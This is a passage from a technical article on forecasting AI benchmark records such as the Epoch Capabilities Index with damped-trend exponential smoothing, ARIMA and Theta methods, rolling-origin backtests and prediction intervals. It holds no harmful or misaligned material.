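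| φ | Forecast for Sep 2026 | Limit | Reaches 160 | Reaches 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 154.9 | 158.4 | never | never |
| 0.9 | 158.3 | 174.0 | March 2027 | December 2029 |
| 0.98 | 162.6 | 308.8 | September 2026 | June 2027 |
| 1 (Holt) | 164.0 | none | June 2026 | March 2027 |

The choice between φ = 0.8 and φ = 0.98 changes the one-year-ahead forecast by 7.7 points and the long-run limit by 150 points. The actual record passed the limit for φ = 0.8 in March 2026, less than six months after the forecast origin, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55, and it passed 160 in April.

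*Trend methods* recommends keeping φ between 0.8 and 0.98. Below 0.8 the damping is very strong, and close to 1 a damped trend is hard to distinguish from Holt's method in the data. The table shows that the forecast date for the ECI reaching a given value still varies widely within this range.

If the threshold is above the limit, the point forecast has no crossing date. With φ = 0.9, the forecast ECI never reaches 175. If the threshold is just below the limit, small changes can move the crossing date by years. If the final trend had been 10% higher, at 2.92 instead of 2.66, the limit would rise to 176.4. The forecast would then reach 170 in March 2029 instead of December 2029, and it would reach 175 in September 2032.

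The record could still pass 174, even though the forecast never does. Gardner and McKenzie show in *Damped trend exponential smoothing* that φ can be read as a measure of how persistent the trend is. In the simplest version of their model, the present trend continues through each step with probability φ and otherwise drops to zero. The chance that it continues for at least h steps is φ^h, and it lasts for φ/(1 − φ) further steps on average, which is nine quarters at φ = 0.9. The damped forecast is the average over many possible futures, including some in which growth stops next quarter and others in which it continues for a decade.

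At 2.66 points a quarter, the ECI would take ten more quarters to rise from 150.07 to 175. The chance that the trend lasts that long is 0.9^10, or 35%. The same assumptions therefore give about a one-in-three chance of reaching 175 by March 2028, even though the average path never reaches it. This estimate leaves out noise and the possibility that a faster trend replaces the present one. Answering a question about a threshold requires a probability for each date, which a point forecast cannot provide.

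It is debatable whether a trend in AI scores should fade at all. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, agree that strong trends eventually slow, but point out that the slowdown may be far off and that nobody knows when it will come. They mention Moore's law and large technological trends, which can run for decades, and build a method for series that grow faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential curve, such as the quarterly revenue of Amazon Web Services. The ECI frontier has been closer to a straight line, and Epoch fits an undamped line to it, with a slope of 14 points a year since September 2024. This is a reason to seriously consider a φ near 1 for the ECI. The case is weaker for a single benchmark, because its scores must flatten as they approach the maximum.

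For a benchmark scored in per cent, the scale matters as much as φ. The invented benchmark from earlier stood at 60% and had gained 5.8 points a quarter. With φ = 0.9, the forecast on the raw scale approaches 60 + 9 × 5.8 = 112%, so damping alone does not keep it below 100%. On the logit scale, the level is 0.41 and the trend is 0.24, so the forecast approaches about 2.58, which converts back to 93%. This limit results from the assumed φ and is not an estimate of the benchmark's highest possible score.

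### Starting values and fitted parameters

Forecasters who don't set the parameters by hand usually fit them. They run the updates with many combinations of parameters and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared one-step errors. Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* treats the starting level and starting trend as two more parameters to fit this way, so a damped trend has five: α, β\*, φ and the two starting values.

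Many programs maximise the likelihood instead, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a constant variance σ², the logarithm of the likelihood for n observations is

−(n/2) × ln(2πσ²) − (sum of squared errors)/(2σ²)

For any σ, the likelihood is highest when the sum of squared errors is lowest, so maximizing the likelihood and minimizing the squared errors give the same parameters under these assumptions. The two methods can give different parameters if the model lets the size of the errors grow with the level.

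The choice of starting values can change which method the fitting produces. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie took theirs from a straight line fitted to the data. An earlier study of the same series had worked backwards from the end of each one, which often gave negative first forecasts that distorted the fit. In *Why the damped trend works* (2009), Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped trend to 3,003 series from a forecasting competition. When they took the starting values from the first five observations, all three fitted parameters were in the range of a true damped trend for 43% of the series. When they used the whole history, the share was 28%. In the other series, the fitted parameters reduced the damped trend to a simpler method, such as a random walk with drift, or simple smoothing with a fixed early trend that gradually dies out.

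The starting trend has little influence in the ECI example because α and β\* are large enough for later data to replace it. Raising the starting trend by one point would raise the June 2026 forecast by only 0.14. If β\* were 0, no later record could correct the starting trend.

The larger problem is the number of observations. Most benchmark series have six to twelve quarterly values, and several very different settings can fit so few points almost equally well. All four settings below start from 126.51 and 3.49:

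| α | β\* | φ | Sum of squared errors | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 27.7 | 156.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 26.0 | 158.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 27.7 | 160.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 27.9 | 157.5 |

Holt's undamped method and the damped trend with φ = 0.9 have the same sum of squared errors to one decimal place, so the seven records are no basis for choosing between them. However, the damped forecast levels off at 174, while the undamped forecast rises without limit. In the last row, the trend equals the most recent change, and the fit is about as good as in the other rows.

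Letting the starting values vary improves the fit but not the forecast. With α = 0, β\* = 0, φ = 0.85, a starting level of 118.8 and a starting trend of 8.2, the sum of squared errors falls to 6.4, even though it now includes an error for March 2024. These settings produce a fixed curve through the points. The curve's limit is 165.3, and its forecast for June 2026 is 156.1, slightly worse than the forecast from the hand-set damped trend. It also implies a level of 118.8 in December 2023, when the record was 126.2. Software that searches only for the smallest error could easily choose settings like these.

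*Forecasting very short time series*, another chapter of the online textbook, says that with short series anything with more than one or two parameters forecasts poorly because of estimation error. It recommends the AICc, a criterion for choosing between models that balances fit against complexity. The AICc adds a penalty of

2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

for k estimated quantities and n observations. A fully fitted damped trend has k = 6, since the variance of the errors also counts. With seven observations the last denominator is zero, so the AICc does not exist. With twelve, the penalty is 28.8, compared with 5.3 for drift, which has k = 2. The damped trend would have to fit far better than drift to overcome that difference.

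The software's output can show other signs of the problem. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details*, the documentation for a statistics package, explains that the program calculates each parameter's standard error from the curvature of the sum of squared errors. If the sum barely changes as φ moves from 0.9 to 1, the curvature is slight and the standard error is large. A fitted φ near 1 suggests that Holt's method may be enough. Seasonal patterns, such as a burst of releases every spring, are even harder to estimate. *Know your time series*, a chapter of another forecasting book, gives nine quarterly observations as the minimum for exponential smoothing with a seasonal component, and warns that noisy series need many more.

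For a series this short, fixing most of the parameters in advance is more sensible. SAS, for example, lets the user fix some and fit the rest. Imperfect values may reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for simple smoothing. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a study in which a rough search for α gave forecasts whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a full search. That result does not extend to φ when forecasting several steps ahead, since different values of φ give very different forecasts in the ECI example. The forecaster can set α and β\* by judgement, repeat the forecast with φ at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98, and publish all three results. Someone with many benchmark series could also choose one set of parameters that minimises the total error across all of them. This gives more data per parameter, but it assumes that the benchmarks behave alike.

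### ARIMA and the Theta method

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models describe a series by its changes and past forecast errors instead of a level and a trend. In ARIMA(p, d, q), the forecaster takes differences between neighbouring values d times, then predicts the differenced series from its last p values and the last q forecast errors. The drift method is ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant.

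The two families overlap. In their 1985 paper, Gardner and McKenzie show that simple smoothing gives the best forecasts for a certain ARIMA(0,1,1) process, Holt's method for an ARIMA(0,2,2) and the damped trend for an ARIMA(1,1,2). For simple smoothing the equation is short:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = e(t) − (1 − α)e(t − 1)

With α = 0.8, a fifth of each forecast error disappears in the next step and the rest is permanent. The link to ARIMA gives exponential smoothing a statistical model of its errors, which a forecaster needs for prediction intervals. ARIMA adds little to point forecasts from seven values. It allows many more combinations of p, d and q, and ARIMA(0,2,2) requires taking differences twice, which leaves only five values to fit.

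The Theta method is simpler. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that its standard form is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing plus a constant drift of half the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole series. Theta halves the trend once, whereas a damped trend shrinks it a little more at each step. The fitted slope for the seven ECI records is 4.05 points a quarter, so Theta adds 2.03 a quarter. With α = 0.8 it forecasts 155.9 for June 2026, which is close to the damped trend's 156.6 and just as far from the drift forecast that did best. The two methods differ more at long range, because Theta's forecast has no upper limit. It reaches 175 in December 2028, while the damped trend with φ = 0.9 never does.

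## Testing accuracy several steps ahead

The best method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed with the forecast origin, so the forecaster should repeat the forecast from many origins and average the errors. Forecasters call this a rolling-origin backtest.

A close fit to past data cannot replace such a test. Petropoulos and colleagues recall that, in a series of forecasting competitions, ARIMA models fitted past values very well but did less well on new data because they had fitted some of the noise.

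### The rolling-origin backtest

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the methods, scale, horizons and error measure before looking at any results.
2. Choose a first origin that leaves enough history to fit the methods, for example four quarterly values.
3. Cut the data off at the origin and refit every method to what remains, including any smoothing parameters and starting values.
4. Forecast every horizon, for example one to four quarters ahead, and store the forecasts.
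5. Move the origin forward by one quarter and repeat until there are no outcomes left to compare with.
6. Average the errors separately for each horizon, and compare every method with persistence and drift on the same origins and dates.

The next table applies this to the ten quarter-end ECI records from March 2024 to June 2026, with the first origin in December 2024. Holt's method and the damped trend use the same hand-set parameters as before (α = 0.8, β\* = 0.3, and φ = 0.9 for the damped trend), so only the level and trend change from one origin to the next. The figures are mean absolute errors (MAE) in ECI points.

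| Horizon | Number of forecasts | Persistence | Drift | Holt's method | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 6 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 quarters | 5 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 quarters | 4 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 quarters | 3 | 13.8 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The three methods with a trend are within 0.2 points of each other at one quarter but up to 2.4 points apart at four quarters, so a one-step test could not have shown which was best. Persistence inevitably does badly at every horizon because the record rises every quarter, which makes drift the more demanding baseline here.

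The damped trend seems to do better four quarters ahead than three because the two rows cover different origins. The September 2025 origin produced the largest three-quarter error, 5.9 points, but its four-quarter outcome is missing from the data. On the three origins that have all four outcomes, the damped trend's error rises with the horizon, from 0.7 points one quarter ahead to 1.6, 2.5 and then 2.7 points four quarters ahead. A backtest should either use the same origins for every horizon or state how many forecasts each average contains.

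Four quarters ahead, drift was 5.1 points too high on average and Holt's method 3.5 points too high, while the damped trend was 2.7 points too low.

Averaging errors over several benchmarks requires a common unit. Percentage errors don't work for the ECI, because its zero point is arbitrary. An error of 3 points is 2% of a score of 150, but it would be 6% if Epoch had set the scale 100 points lower. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, recommend the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the absolute value of each error by the mean absolute error of one-step persistence forecasts on the data before the origin, then averages the results. On a frontier series the divisor is the mean gain per step, because the record never falls. At the September 2025 origin it was 3.9 points, so the damped trend's error of 5.9 points for June 2026 gives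 a scaled error of 1.5.

### Overlapping forecasts

The three four-quarter forecasts in the table start in December 2024, March 2025 and June 2025, so they all cover the second half of 2025 and are not independent tests. If the record had jumped unusually far in that half-year, all three would have missed in the same direction.

For persistence, the overlap is easy to quantify. Suppose the quarterly gains vary independently around a fixed average. Neighbouring four-quarter errors share three quarters out of four, so their correlation is 0.75. The first and third share two quarters, which gives 0.5. The average signed error of the three forecasts is then about as uncertain as the average of

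3²/(3 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)) = 9/7 ≈ 1.3

independent errors. The ranking is correspondingly fragile. Leaving out the December 2024 origin changes the four-quarter MAE to 4.1 for the damped trend, 3.0 for drift and 2.1 for Holt's method, so the best of the three becomes the worst.

One remedy is to space the forecast origins a full horizon apart. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) did this with eight origins per series, then averaged the errors within each series before testing for significance. For one-year forecasts, eight such origins would require eight years of outcomes as well as the initial history, but few AI benchmarks stay useful for even two years.

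The other remedy is to use more benchmarks, but their results are not independent either. A single strong model can set records on a dozen benchmarks in the same week, and a forecaster who did not anticipate its release will predict scores that are too low on all of them.

### Later information in a backtest

A backtest overstates accuracy if anything from after the origin influences the forecast. The ECI table above has this problem because it uses the same late edition of the index as the earlier example, so it is only weak evidence about the methods.

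Dates can also leak later information into a backtest. If a developer released a model on 28 June and a tester published its score in August, a forecaster working on 30 June did not have that score. The backtest should select data by publication date, even if the series uses release dates. It should also leave out later corrections. The errors in FrontierMath came to light in 2026, so a backtest of a 2025 forecast should not use a ceiling that allows for them.

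Tuning can also leak future information into a backtest. With φ = 0.95 instead of 0.9, the damped trend's four-quarter MAE in the ECI example would fall from 2.7 to 1.9 points. But nobody could have known this when making the forecasts, because the first four-quarter outcome arrived only in December 2025, six months after the last of the three origins. A valid backtest would have to fix φ in advance or estimate it from other benchmarks whose outcomes were already known.

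Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used hindsight deliberately. They compared their own model with a moving average whose decay rate they had chosen after the fact to give the best results. They labelled it clearly, and this hindsight made the test harder for their own model. Tuning a new method in the same way would make its results look better than they are.

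Testing only benchmarks that are still popular today also uses knowledge of the future, because it leaves out those that models mastered quickly or that testers gave up on. An abandoned benchmark's record stays flat after its last test. It is better to treat the later quarters as missing, because counting them as outcomes would favor persistence and heavy damping even though nobody was still measuring progress.

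### Evidence for damping from forecasting competitions

Most of the general evidence for damping comes from competitions in which researchers forecast withheld values of many series. Gardner and McKenzie introduced the damped trend in 1985 after early results suggested that forecasters could improve accuracy by damping or ignoring trends that were unlikely to persist. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) describes the third such competition, which used 3,003 series.

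The Theta method, which halves the fitted trend, was the most accurate in M3. Hyndman lists its average error as 13.0%, compared with 14.0% for an automatic ARIMA method. These are symmetric percentage errors, which divide the size of each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. He also recalculated the results with MASE and added his own software:

| Method | MASE on the M3 series |
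|---|---|
| Theta | 1.39 |
| Average of the two automatic methods below | 1.40 |
| Exponential smoothing, type chosen automatically | 1.43 |
| ARIMA, type chosen automatically | 1.45 |
| ARIMA, original competition entry | 1.54 |

These averages cover horizons of up to 18 steps, so they do not show how the advantage of a smaller trend changes with distance. The table also has no row for the damped trend alone. McKenzie and Gardner (2010) cite a separate analysis of the M3 series, by Hyndman and three co-authors, which found that using a damped trend for every series compared favourably with choosing a method for each series by an information criterion. Gardner also quotes a 2008 review that called the damped trend "a benchmark forecasting method for all others to beat". He helped to invent the method, but other researchers wrote the review and carried out the analysis.

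*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) extended the comparison to 100,000 series and 61 methods, and evaluated prediction intervals as well as point forecasts.

The competitions support damping as a default for a large and mixed collection of series, but they are weaker evidence for any one series with a strong trend. Gardner and McKenzie suggest that damping does well partly because fitting often reduces it to a simpler method that suits the series. A typical benchmark provides only about eight quarterly values, and with so little data, fitting can easily select the wrong method. The shortest quarterly series in M3 had 16 values, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*.

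The M3 series also came from different fields. The International Institute of Forecasters counts 828 microeconomic series, 731 macroeconomic, 519 industrial, 413 demographic, 308 financial and 204 others. Sales can fall after a period of growth, and damping reduces the error when a forecast extends that growth too far. A benchmark record cannot fall, so leaving a forecast undamped is less risky. But a percentage score has a maximum, unlike sales. The competition results could therefore overstate the value of damping for the ECI and understate it for a benchmark close to its maximum.

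### When a forecaster flattens the trend

Cherif's study separates series with strong trends from the rest. It compares two models from the same family as Chronos-2 with drift, Theta, a seasonal version of persistence, and exponential smoothing with an undamped trend. The study uses 36 series from fields such as energy, weather and finance. Its total of 1,728 forecasts counts each of the six methods separately, so there were 288 forecasting tasks.

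To measure the strength of a trend, Cherif split each series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, and calculated

trend strength = max(0, 1 − variance of remainder/variance of trend plus remainder)

The result is close to 1 when the trend accounts for nearly all of the movement and close to 0 when noise does. He then divided the series at the median, 0.816. The table gives the MASE for four of the methods:

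| Method | All series | Weaker trend | Stronger trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Theta | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing, undamped | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| Drift | 2.16 | 2.27 | 2.05 |

Chronos-Bolt was clearly more accurate than exponential smoothing on the series with weaker trends. On the series with stronger trends, its average error was still lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it had the best result on only 44% of those series.

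Cherif looked for the cause in artificial series whose true trend he knew. He forecast 24 steps ahead and divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the forecast had the correct slope, and 0 means it was flat.

| True trend | Exponential smoothing, undamped | Theta | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Rise that levels off | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
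| Exponential growth | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt flattened every trend. This helps when an apparent trend is mostly noise, which explains its success on the weaker series. On a straight line, it underestimates growth by about a fifth. For an ECI gaining 3.9 points a quarter, that would make a one-year forecast about 3 points too low.

Undamped smoothing followed the straight line almost exactly but rose 34% too steeply when the true trend was levelling off. Gardner and McKenzie designed the damped trend for this case, but Cherif did not include it. His results show how much error comes from flattening the forecast too much or too little, but not whether a damped trend with a suitable φ would have done better than both methods.

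The ECI record has risen in nearly a straight line, so its trend strength is close to 1, but that alone does not justify an undamped forecast. The exchange-rate series in Cherif's data had a trend strength of 0.994, yet every method did badly on them, with a MASE between 2.7 and 2.9. A random walk can move far enough in one direction to look like a strong trend, even though its past direction does not help predict its next step. Cherif's rule of choosing the method by trend strength also did not beat using Chronos every time on held-out datasets.

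### One-step tests on AI scores

Thomas and colleagues tested the damped trend on AI scores, but they used fixed-model series. They covered 19 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families and 12 collections of questions on subjects including patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and software vulnerabilities. For each model and collection, they used scores on earlier questions to forecast the score on the next year's or next month's questions. Each forecast drew on at least five years or 12 months of unbroken history. The monthly tests covered only ten collections because the other two lacked usable monthly dates.

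They ran a separate monthly test on LiveCodeBench, using published results for 28 models. The table gives the MAE in percentage points:

| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
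| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The damped trend's error was 20% lower than persistence's on the ten monthly collections, but 18% higher on the yearly data and 2% higher on LiveCodeBench. Simple smoothing, which has no trend, beat the damped trend in both main tests.

Most of the change between monthly and yearly data probably comes from sampling noise, which smoothing reduces. In one of the collections, models summarise medical abstracts within set limits, and each summary is marked right or wrong. The collection has 10,000 abstracts a year but only about 740 with a known date in each month. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points for a year and 1.8 for a month.

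If a model's true score stays constant and each monthly score includes independent noise, the typical error of simple smoothing is √(1/(2 − α)) times that of persistence, or 0.79 times when α = 0.4. The ratio in the monthly tests was also 0.79 (1.37 divided by 1.74), so averaging out noise could account for the whole gain, though the fitted values of α may have been different.

Yearly data have less noise to remove, and a model's true score has more time to shift between observations. The latest year's score is therefore accurate and the most relevant, so averaging it with older scores makes the forecast worse. A fitted damped trend has a further disadvantage because it can have up to five parameters. The shortest collection covers seven years, so its first forecast had only five yearly scores from which to estimate them.

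On LiveCodeBench, small monthly samples make the scores noisy, but the real change is also large, since the average of all past months missed by more than 15 points. Smoothing reduces the noise but also brings in older scores from a very different level, and the two effects roughly cancel.

The ranking on LiveCodeBench is also uncertain. Persistence led the damped trend by only 0.2 points, over at most 12 target months. The researchers found that persistence still beat the average of all past scores when they left out single months or groups of models, or equalised the number of problems per month. These checks do not show that it would reliably beat the damped trend.

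The large number of models adds less evidence than it seems to, because if one month's questions are unusually hard, most of the 19 models will score lower and their forecasts will miss in the same direction. Thomas and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average error across models for each collection and date. Persistence's monthly advantage over the historical average then shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's fell from 38% to 23%. This also explains why persistence was worse than the historical average at picking the best model for the next month even though its forecasts were more accurate, since an error that all models share affects the forecast scores but not their order.

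All of these tests use point forecasts one step ahead for unchanged models, so they do not show how well a damped trend forecasts a frontier record a year from now. The paper has a longer-range result for persistence but not for smoothing. Using a score from 48 months ago is the same as making a persistence forecast 48 months ahead, and the 90th-percentile error was 2.5 points higher at 48 months than at one month. Persistence did well in the yearly tests but is unlikely to do as well on a frontier series, because new models push the scores upward.

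### Forecasting the next record

Erdil and Sevilla worked on records directly. Since AI benchmarks offered few record improvements, they began with speedrunning, in which players try to complete a computer game as fast as possible. They collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each a particular game with its own rules. Improvements became smaller as records accumulated, roughly following a power law:

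size of improvement number t ≈ A × t^β

Here size is the logarithm of the old time divided by the new time, A sets the size of the first improvement, and β is negative. The researchers let A and β vary between categories but assumed both came from common distributions, so the estimates for a category with few records also use data from the others.

They fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of each later improvement. The model's mean absolute error was 0.59%, compared with 0.68% for the moving average tuned with hindsight and 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. The root mean squared errors were much closer, at 3.20%, 3.32% and 3.33%, because all three methods failed to predict the few very large improvements. The model's advantage over the moving average in root mean squared error was not statistically significant.

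Forecasting the record on a given date also requires predicting when improvements will happen, so Erdil and Sevilla simulated the gaps between records as well as their sizes. Eight weeks ahead, their forecasts had a root mean squared error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for persistence. They report a very small p-value for this difference. However, they started a new forecast at each record from the 15th to the 45th, and records in a popular game can be much less than eight weeks apart. Many of the forecasts must have overlapped, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

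The result for machine learning is more limited. Erdil and Sevilla converted error rates to the logit scale, fitted a similar model to 254 benchmarks and forecast only the last improvement on each. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements. The data came from a public collection of results up to November 2021, before today's large language models, and included tasks such as face detection and image classification. The fitted β was −0.57, so the tenth improvement would typically be about 27% as large as the first.

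| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16.9% | 24.0% |
| Geometric decay | 10.8% | 17.3% |
| Power-law decay | 10.6% | 16.9% |

Every test case was an actual improvement, so a forecast of no improvement could never be right, though in real use it would often be right for a few months at a time. The test also didn't use the date of the next record. It split the data by record number instead of calendar date, so the model could be trained on a 2021 record from one benchmark before forecasting a 2018 record on another.

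The geometric version resembles a damped trend, because each improvement is a constant fraction of the one before. The main difference is that its improvements shrink with each new record instead of each quarter. The data could not distinguish it from the power law. The choice between them matters a great deal for long-range forecasts, because geometric decay approaches a fixed limit on the logit scale, while a power law with β = −0.57 keeps rising without limit. Erdil and Sevilla did not compare either version with exponential smoothing on the machine-learning data, because the series were too short to build a good moving average.

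### A test for frontier scores

None of these studies tests exponential smoothing several steps ahead on frontier scores. A suitable test would need the following design:

- Benchmarks: every one that meets a rule set in advance, such as six quarters of comparable scores, including those that developers no longer use.
- Data: only the scores, corrections and ceilings that were public at each origin.
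- Methods: persistence, drift, simple smoothing, Holt's method, Theta and a damped trend with φ fixed at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98.
- Horizons: one to four quarters, with the same origins for all methods.
- Results: the MAE and average signed error at each horizon, in the original units and as MASE, with separate figures for records near the ceiling and for those far from it.
- Uncertainty: a range for the difference between each method and drift, which the researcher obtains by resampling whole calendar periods so that benchmarks affected by the same model releases stay together.

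The last item determines how much such a test could establish. Suppose 40 benchmarks each provide one forecast a year ahead, and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.3. The average error is then about as uncertain as the average of

40/(1 + 39 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure would be about 8. Adding benchmarks from the same year would barely help, so the test should cover as many different years as possible. It should also compare methods on the same forecasts, since a surprise release that raises every error by a similar amount largely cancels out in the difference between two methods that were both too low.

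## Prediction intervals and whether they are calibrated

The damped-trend forecast for June 2026 put the ECI at 156.6, which was 5.9 points too low. The forecaster needs a prediction interval to judge whether an error of that size should have been surprising.

### The variance of a damped-trend forecast

The width of the interval follows from the update equations. Suppose the next observation comes in e points above its forecast. The method then raises its level by αe and its trend by αβ\*e. One step later the extra trend adds φαβ\*e to the forecast, the step after that it adds φ²αβ\*e, and so on. After j steps, the original surprise has moved the series by c(j) × e, where

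c(j) = α + αβ\*(φ + φ² + … + φ^j)

The error of a forecast h steps ahead is the latest surprise plus the lasting effects of all the earlier ones since the forecast origin:

e(t + h) + c(1)e(t + h − 1) + … + c(h − 1)e(t + 1)

If the surprises are independent and all have the variance σ², their variances add up, so the variance of the forecast error is

v(h) = σ² × [1 + c(1)² + … + c(h − 1)²]

SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives the same formula with γ in place of β\*. If the surprises are also normally distributed, an 80% interval extends 1.28 × √v(h) on each side of the forecast, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 × √v(h).

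With the settings from the ECI example (α = 0.8, β\* = 0.3 and φ = 0.9), c(1), c(2) and c(3) are 1.02, 1.21 and 1.39. The standard deviation of the forecast error is therefore σ one quarter ahead, 1.43σ two quarters ahead, 1.87σ three quarters ahead and 2.33σ four quarters ahead. The four-quarter value is larger than the 2σ of a random walk because each forecast error also changes the estimated trend.

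Damping limits how fast the interval widens. As j grows, c(j) approaches 2.96, so the variance eventually rises by a constant amount per step. In Holt's method, c(j) grows without limit and the variance rises with the cube of the horizon. With σ at 2.35 points, an 80% interval three years ahead would extend 18 points to each side for the damped trend and 24 for Holt's method.

The formula assumes that the model is correct and that the forecaster knows its parameters. According to *Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a chapter of a book on exponential smoothing, forecasters should ideally allow for uncertainty about the choice of model, its parameters and future surprises. Most allow only for future surprises.

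### Intervals for the ECI

The forecaster has to estimate σ from past one-step errors. At the September 2025 origin there were six: 0.35, 3.81, 3.36, −1.18, −0.54 and −0.36 points. The first is not a fair test, because the starting trend came from the very change it was forecasting. The other five give

σ = √(27.6/5) ≈ 2.35

The intervals around the damped-trend forecasts are then:

| End of quarter | Forecast | 80% interval | 95% interval | Actual record |
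|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 152.5 | 149.5 to 155.5 | 147.9 to 157.1 | 155.1 |
| March 2026 | 154.6 | 150.3 to 158.9 | 148.1 to 161.2 | 158.6 |
| June 2026 | 156.6 | 150.9 to 162.2 | 147.9 to 165.2 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | 158.3 | 151.3 to 165.3 | 147.6 to 169.0 | at least 167 |

The last outcome comes from a later edition of the index, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The 80% intervals contained the first two records, but the last two were above them. All four records were inside the 95% intervals. The 5.9-point error in June was only slightly larger than expected, since the record was 0.3 points above the upper bound of the 80% interval.

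Small choices can change this count. If the forecaster had kept the first error, σ would have been 2.15 and the March record would have fallen outside the interval by less than a hundredth of a point.

The same normal distribution gives the chance that the record is at or above a threshold on a given date. Because a record never falls, this is also the chance that it has reached the threshold by then. For 160 points, the chance was 22% by the end of June 2026 and 38% by the end of September. The record reached 160 in April.

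The lower bound for December, 149.5, is impossible because the record already stood at 150. A running maximum can fall only if someone revises the scores, and Epoch fixes the score of the record holder, GPT-5, at 150. The normal distribution still gives a 15% chance of a December record below 150. The forecaster can raise any lower bound below 150 to 150 without losing coverage. This narrows the interval but does not prevent misses above it.

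A benchmark scored in per cent also has an upper limit. To respect both limits, the forecaster can calculate the interval on the logit scale and convert its two ends back to percentages. If the forecast logit is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the 80% interval runs from 1.36 to 2.64. This converts to a range of 80% to 93% around a forecast of 88%, which extends further below the forecast than above it. The conversion keeps values in the same order, so any outcome inside the interval on one scale is inside it on the other.

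The size of the errors can also depend on the level of the series. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* describes two versions of each smoothing method, one with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors. With the same parameters, the two versions give identical point forecasts but different prediction intervals. Multiplicative errors may suit a time horizon measured in hours, since longer time horizons tend to have larger errors, but they make no sense for the ECI because its zero point is arbitrary.

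### Why these intervals are often too narrow

Five errors are too few to estimate σ reliably. Even if they came from a normal distribution, an 80% confidence interval for the true σ would run from about 1.7 to 4.1 points. The multiplier of 1.28 is correct only when σ is known, so one-step intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes would cover only 74% on average. Student's t distribution, which allows for an estimated σ, gives a multiplier of 1.48 for five errors. With that multiplier, the upper bound for June 2026 would have been 163.0, just high enough to include the actual record.

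The ECI errors do not look like draws from one normal distribution. The two large surprises of late 2024 account for 93% of the sum of squared errors, and three small errors with the opposite sign follow them. Using only the three errors from 2025 would have given a σ of 0.78, and all four outcomes would have been above the 95% intervals.

The smoothing parameters are uncertain too, and *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, by Snyder, Ord and Koehler, develops intervals that allow for this. Uncertainty about the choice of model is harder to allow for. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* leaves it out, but cites work by Hyndman showing that the choice of model is probably a much larger source of error than the parameters.

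The ECI example has the same problem. Holt's method and the damped trend fitted the seven records equally well, but their forecasts for June 2026 were 160.6 and 156.6, and neither interval reflects this disagreement. A simple remedy is to weight the two models equally. The combined forecast is 158.6, and its variance is the average of the two variances plus the square of half the gap between the forecasts. The resulting 80% interval is about 152.3 to 164.9, which contains the actual record of 162.5. It is 1.3 points wider than the damped trend's interval, but most of the improvement comes from moving the centre up by two points.

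Fitting makes the problem worse because it chooses the parameters that minimize past errors. For the seven records, the best fit set α and β\* to zero and had a sum of squared errors of 6.4, so σ would be √(6.4/7) = 0.96. Every c(j) is then also zero, so the interval has the same width at every horizon. The 80% interval for June 2026 would have been 154.9 to 157.3, and the record was more than 5 points above the top of that range.

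Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, compared fitting errors with forecasting errors on the 1,001 series of an early forecasting competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to what theory predicts in model fitting, but much higher in real forecasts for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

A structural break can make intervals too narrow if it happens after the forecast origin, and too wide if it happens before. The ECI record began to rise faster after the September 2025 origin, and the formula had no way to include that change. A break before the origin leaves large errors in the history, which inflate the estimated variance. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested forecasting methods on artificial series, including one with such a break, where the 80% intervals of every classical method covered between 96.6 and 99.9%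 of outcomes.

### Measured coverage

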